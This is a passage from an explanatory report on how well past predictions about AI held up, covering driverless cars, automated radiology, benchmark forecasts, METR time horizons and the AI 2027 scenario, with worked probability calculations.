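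Speed is another hardware limit. Astra normally decides where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. When experimenters let Astra control a four-legged robot directly, it had 20 milliseconds for each decision. The model could not keep up, and the robot ran for only five seconds. Faster chips or a smaller model might fix this without any new insight into walking.

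The kind of everyday judgement that Guo and colleagues tested is the best candidate for a task that is difficult in itself, because it needs no robot and photographs are plentiful. Giving the models more time to reason, or tools for examining the picture, helped only modestly. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80 percent of those failures had the same cause.

Even so, a lack of training data could be part of the explanation. People rarely write down what anyone can see at a glance, so very few photo captions may teach a model these things. The gap is also shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 30 percent on these questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent two months later. Recognising objects in photographs also looked intrinsically difficult when Moravec published his book, but it turned out to need mainly more data and faster chips.

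## Why did driverless cars and automated radiology take longer than promised?

In 2012, programs became good at recognising objects in photographs. Driving and reading medical scans both involve a lot of looking, so they then seemed ready for automation. Company leaders and at least one famous researcher predicted when this would happen, often giving dates about five years away, and those dates have now passed.

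### What the companies promised

| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from 2017. Rides without one opened to the public there in October 2020 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan sold only systems that assist a driver |
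| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers | 2021 | Never launched. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Nearly all Lyft cars still had human drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
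| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM shut the service down in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | about 2022 | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, and about 71,000 rides a day in March 2026 |

Zimmer's prediction was much further off than Brin's, which was right if a ride with a safety driver counts and about three years too early if it doesn't.

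Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reprints a list of 20 executives' predictions he collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if a person can help it remotely. A passenger who pays for a ride in San Francisco in a car with nobody at the wheel might reasonably call it driverless.

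### Where Waymo stood in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026: *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026: *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

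Waymo (2026) reports that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026. The company was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* cites state regulator data showing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. But Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive to provide.

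By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had about three crashes involving a death or serious injury. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a gap of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury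 crashes is 90 percent. The two analyses cover different distances and measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but Waymo's numbers alone give a rosier picture.

Both comparisons cover only the places where Waymo has chosen to drive. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and covers cities that get hardly any snow. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. There is still strong evidence that the cars injure far fewer people on those streets than the drivers they replace.

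### Why a good demonstration proves so little

Suppose a car makes one decision every second and gets 99.99 percent of them right. It will average one mistake every 10,000 seconds, or about every 2.8 hours.

A journalist who takes a half-hour ride sees 1,800 decisions. The chance that all of them are right is

0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84,

so five journalists out of six will have a perfect ride. If the company then gives 500,000 rides a week, each lasting 15 minutes, its cars will make about 45,000 mistakes a week.

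Most of those mistakes would be harmless, such as braking slightly late. But American drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles per hour is one every 52,000 hours of driving. A car that makes a mistake every 2.8 hours can match that rate only if fewer than one in 18,000 of its mistakes injures somebody.

Improving a system from 99 to 99.99 percent accuracy means removing 99 of every 100 mistakes. The ones that remain tend to happen in unusual situations, for which a system that learns from examples has the fewest examples. A forecaster in 2015 who saw a car drive itself across town could easily have underestimated how much work was left.

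### RAND's 275 million miles

Even a company with a safe enough car has to show that it is safe, which takes a very long time because deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109. If a driverless car is exactly as dangerous, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, because otherwise a car as dangerous as a human driver could too easily get through the test by luck:

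(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F

n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to show that their death rate is no worse than the human rate. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, less than half a percent of that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess injury rates.

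Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding roughly 50 million a quarter, so it has passed that distance by now. But the calculation assumes that nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Under the same method, counting one such death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and counting two raises it to about 580 million. Counting only deaths that the driverless car caused would require a comparison with a human death rate calculated the same way.

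RAND concluded that companies could not prove by test driving alone, before releasing their cars, that the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo has collected most of its safety evidence by carrying customers, first in one city and then in others. Some of the delay would have happened even if engineers had finished a perfect car in 2017, because nobody could have known it was perfect.

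### The people who still help

Waymo could open its service before its cars could handle every unusual situation, because a car that can't handle one can usually stop and wait for help. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of people who provide this help. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote workers look at a car's camera images and instruct it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for going out to a stranded car to fix problems such as a door that a passenger left open.

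Companies do not publish how often their cars need remote help. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, but he gives no measurement. The number affects whether the cars count as "driverless". It also affects profit, because one worker who can look after fifty cars costs far less per ride than one who can look after three.

This arrangement works badly when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The earlier arithmetic treats mistakes as independent, but a single power cut can confuse a whole fleet.

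Brooks also encountered a Waymo outside his house on a steep San Francisco street. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past its side, and the Waymo tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, and it did, but it tried to pass twice more before turning round. He thinks a remote worker stepped in. A human driver would have understood a man waving her back from a truck. This is the sort of tacit knowledge that Collins illustrated with a driver's glance. Waymo's record shows that a car can be very safe without much of it.

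### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, a deadline that passed in 2021, though he allowed that it might take ten.

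In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters for radiology. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiology systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and that some draft a preliminary interpretation.

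But demand for radiologists grew. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners, so the shortage suggests that hospitals want to do more scanning than they can staff, though it isn't direct evidence of whether software can read the scans.

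A radiologist's job is broader than the tasks that AI products automate. Each product usually looks for one or a few problems, such as bleeding in the brain, in one kind of scan. A radiologist has to notice any problem, including a tumour on a scan that another doctor ordered for a broken rib. Reading images is also only part of the work. A 2013 study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that it took up a little over a third of radiologists' time. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. If software cut reading time by 20 percent, it would save only about 7 percent of their working hours.

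The software may not save even that much. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a program catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy patients. The radiologist has to check about 59 flags, about 50 of which are false. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down for this reason.

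In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from those systems, it gave a higher score to a patient with pneumonia than to one without 93 percent of the time. At a third hospital it did so only 82 percent of the time, a drop in accuracy that radiologists do not usually show when they change jobs. About a third of the patients in one of the training systems had pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred in the other, so a network could score well by working out where an X-ray came from. The researchers found that networks could do this almost perfectly.

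**Liability.** If a radiologist misses a cancer, it is clear whom the patient can sue, and the radiologist has insurance. Companies mostly sell their programs as aids, which leaves the doctor responsible, so the doctor still has to look at the scan. One exception is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Since 2022, European rules have allowed the program to report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It signs off only those it rates as normal with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. Wu warns that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes, so even a doctor who only supervises needs the training that Hinton wanted to stop.

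Demand for scans is growing because populations are ageing and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and more useful. If the number of scans grew by 4 percent a year, the increase would cancel out the 7 percent saving within two years. Hinton's argument assumed a fixed amount of work for people and machines to divide.

### A sceptic's record

Rodney Brooks made a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Few optimists have done anything similar. In January 2026, he concluded that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

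He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He gave 2028 for driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities, and for a robot that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026 he already scored both predictions as correct. He is very probably right, since Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 for the taxi prediction to fail. But a prediction of this kind also comes true if the thing never happens, so a forecaster could get an excellent score by naming late dates for everything.

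He did take a risk when he predicted that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling the prediction, though he admits that he had no idea what the thing would be and was lucky with the date. That is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

His clearest miss was predicting that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In his January 2025 update, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. He does not count it as a full miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. Both points about the technology are fair, but most passengers would say that the service had arrived.

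Brooks was also too optimistic about space tourism. He expected regular weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and they have not started. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it did so within about two months. Over eight years, his predictions were far closer than those of the car executives, but he expected the driverless service that did work to progress more slowly than it did.

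### How much of the delay was missing capability?

The promises that driverless cars would arrive between 2017 and 2020 failed mainly because the cars were not good enough. Arizona explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside on public roads from March 2018, and Phoenix has wide streets and good weather. If permission had been the main obstacle, Waymo could have opened a large driverless service there that year. It did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

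Since then, more of the delay has come from deployment. Waymo has had to build cars, map cities, hire support staff and collect evidence of safety in each new place. Deployment also depends on trust. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, the company was not fully open about it, and GM suspended the service within weeks. But driverless cars still lack some capabilities. Brooks reports that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Waymo has also yet to show that its cars can handle cities with heavy snow.

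In radiology, AI became capable of a narrow task before it changed the job as a whole. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent without reducing the number of cancers found. That was seven years after Hinton spoke, so he was roughly right about this one task, although people still read every scan. Both causes have slowed automation of the whole job. The British health service is about 30 percent short of radiologists and has a strong reason to fill the gap with software, but it has not been able to. Liability may explain part of this. The rest of the explanation is that no product can yet do all of a radiologist's work reliably in a hospital whose scans were not in its training data.

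Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, as Hinton advised, fewer new radiologists would have started work from about 2022, in the middle of the shortage.

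## Have recent forecasts been too slow?

The car executives named dates that were too early. Since 2021, researchers have also collected forecasts that are easier to check, in which people predict a number, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain day. Most of these forecasts about what AI can do were too low.

### MATH and the first surprises

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students. The top model at the time got about 7 percent right. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50 percent. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed these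 forecasts in 2023, reports that the forecasters were closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57 percent, and it rose to 68.

Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower. The forecasters did better on the contest's two vision benchmarks. Their forecasts were about two points too low for recognising actions in videos and about four points too high for recognising images altered to fool the program.

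A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The table shows how likely they thought the AI results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

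| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

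A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had a more mixed result. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, so the questions as a whole showed no bias. Prieto doubted that all the questions measured AI progress. For example, some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

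AI researchers, too, became worse at predicting milestones just as progress sped up. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, such as write a high-school history essay or fold laundry. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six had come later or were overdue. But AI Impacts had asked researchers the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. ChatGPT met five of the nine within about three months of the survey, although the researchers had expected each to take between four and ten years.

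Some of the 2022 answers were already wrong when the researchers gave them. They expected that by 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the program Pluribus had met that standard in 2019. Alexander suspects that many people chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, without consulting any model of progress. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. Alexander compares this with Platt's Law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Had the milestones stayed a fixed number of years away like that, their dates would have moved six years, about twice as far as they did.

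### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

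One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most but expected only 32 percent by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

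The panel did no better with LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of hard programming problems. In a survey held from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

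Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53 percent, against a forecast of 23 percent for the end of 2026. A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent meant five correct answers. Three more would raise the score to 53 percent. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely how far off it was.

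Another group had done much better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were the mostly junior AI professionals mentioned earlier, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
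|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
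| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of the survey's timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24 percent, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The median forecast from earlier respondents was below 24 percent for the end of 2025, so o3 exceeded it a year early.

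Out-of-date starting figures explain some of the other misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. The revenue figure was also old, and Epoch AI estimates the true starting point at $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct starting figure.

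### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Problems. People had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when researchers began asking when AI would solve another. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about such problems in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. It required the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

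In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Their estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

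In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The AI researchers had expected to wait about thirty years for what took 21 months. The LEAP experts' error is harder to judge, because they gave a 20 percent chance, and events with that chance should happen one time in five. But it happened in the first of the five years they were considering, and their FrontierMath forecasts were also far too low.

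Although AI solved two of the problems in 2026, LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent, which should earn an excellent score. For 2030 he said 40 percent, twice the panel's median. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off", but it would count as a good forecast under the Clay rules.

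### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks like MATH stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task a model can handle. It works like this:

1. METR collects software tasks and finds out how long each takes a human expert, by timing people or, for many of the longest tasks, by estimating.
2. A model attempts the tasks.
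3. Researchers fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent.

A model with a five-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

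On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent horizon of any model by the end of the year. The record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by year-end. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

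A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Cotra's forecast was much too low. She guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that anyone would be able to measure this.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the previous record, so the estimate alone could not show that the horizon had more than doubled. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, too few to measure a strong model's horizon precisely. Cotra relied partly on which tasks agents had completed. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and other agents had done some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person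 weeks or months. It was reasonable for her to change her forecast, but METR's measurement had not shown the old one to be wrong.

The 80 percent horizon gives a firmer example. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he still thought he was on track.

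### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too high. The 421 forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, which reached 81 percent, by seven points. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling because the forecasters had given sensible reasons for expecting a higher score, such as AI companies' efforts to improve scores on this particular benchmark. Faulty questions probably don't explain the lower score, since the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems.

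Company leaders have often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The four were Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so its count is weak evidence of how accurate leaders are on average. Todd found that leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

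Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a forecast about mathematics that was nearly right. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press coverage later suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. The longer estimate ran out in July 2026, two months before OpenAI's solution. Mayland said his own forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis, and he thought other panellists had given the statement too little weight.

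Most forecasters expected little change in the economy, and they were right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of it would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effects on output or employment so far. But AI use and revenue have grown faster than many forecasters expected. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may still prove too high.

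The revenue forecasts also show why a count made before the deadline will overstate the share of forecasts that were too slow. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be proved wrong in July, but one that was too high cannot be proved wrong until December is over. Todd wrote in October, so some forecasts that were too fast may not yet have been proved wrong. This cannot explain the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro or FrontierMath, which were far too large, but it is a reason not to treat the share of "too slow" forecasts as precise.

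### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, was one of the boldest public forecasts. It described AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. Its early chapters include enough numbers about 2025 to check against what happened, and two of its writers did that in February 2026.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each number changed relative to the scenario. If the scenario predicted that a change would take six months and it took nine, the pace was about 67 percent. They estimated the overall pace at roughly 65 percent, which means a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90 percent.

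The single figure hides a lot of variation:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- AI companies' valuations fell well behind the scenario. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
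- METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in the group's own model. The graph that the group had originally published contained an error, and measured against that curve the pace was only 66 percent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and the median prediction is 84 percent. They scored their own predictions, but they published all of them and how they scored each one. The scenario was too fast by any of these figures, but it was still closer to what happened than most of the forecasts on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro.

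The group's expected dates have moved in both directions. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The scenario has coding automated about two years earlier, but only part of that gap reflects a change of mind. The scenario described the course of events the group thought most likely, and their median dates were later because they saw more ways for progress to be slow than fast.

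In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, down from their previous estimate of five and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

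In November, everyone in the group came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of an estimate by METR. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

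That is a large change to base on one rough estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. But Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, such as extending the recent rate of progress, and these gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. All the methods assume recent trends will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

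### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

The odds of a correct answer make this easier to see. A model that scores 2 percent gets 2 answers right for every 98 wrong, so its odds are 2/98. Suppose the odds double every few months. The score then rises like this:

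2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91 percent

A straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of about 20 percent for the end of this series, but the actual score is 91 percent.

FrontierMath fits this pattern quite well. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score rose from 2 to 40.7 percent, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 34 in 13 months. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been about 89 percent by September 2026. The actual score was 94 percent, so the jump that surprised nearly everyone was only slightly faster than the earlier growth.

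The S-shape may also have misled people about SWE-bench Verified. The best reported score was already about 72 percent, where the curve begins to flatten, when some forecasters argued that scores climb fast once they reach the steep part.

**Forecasters doubted that the faster trend would last.** AI progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether progress would continue at the new rate or return to the old one, so Todd often chose a number halfway between. Cotra did something similar when she raised her estimate from just under 20 hours to 24. If horizons doubled every four months, five hours would become 40 within a year, which was at the edge of the range she thought likely. Choosing a middle number was sensible given the uncertainty, but many people did it about the same trend, so they were all wrong when the trend continued.

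By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, according to Todd, who had expected it to have much more trouble with new ideas than with difficult problems whose answers somebody already knew. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, or at least AI closed it quickly. Many LEAP panellists had shared Todd's expectation. One, a mathematician, wrote that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Others thought that AI would need an entirely new design. One doubted that training could take a model beyond human experts, because people would have to supply problems with a way to score the answers.

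These doubts fit Richard Ngo's warning, in his reply to Mitchell, that human intuitions about difficulty can also lead forecasters to predict dates that are too late. Mayland had Moravec's paradox in mind when he made his forecast. He told the Institute that problems that seem extremely hard to him might be relatively easy for a machine, and that he had to keep his own sense of difficulty from biasing his numbers too much.

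### Who forecast well?

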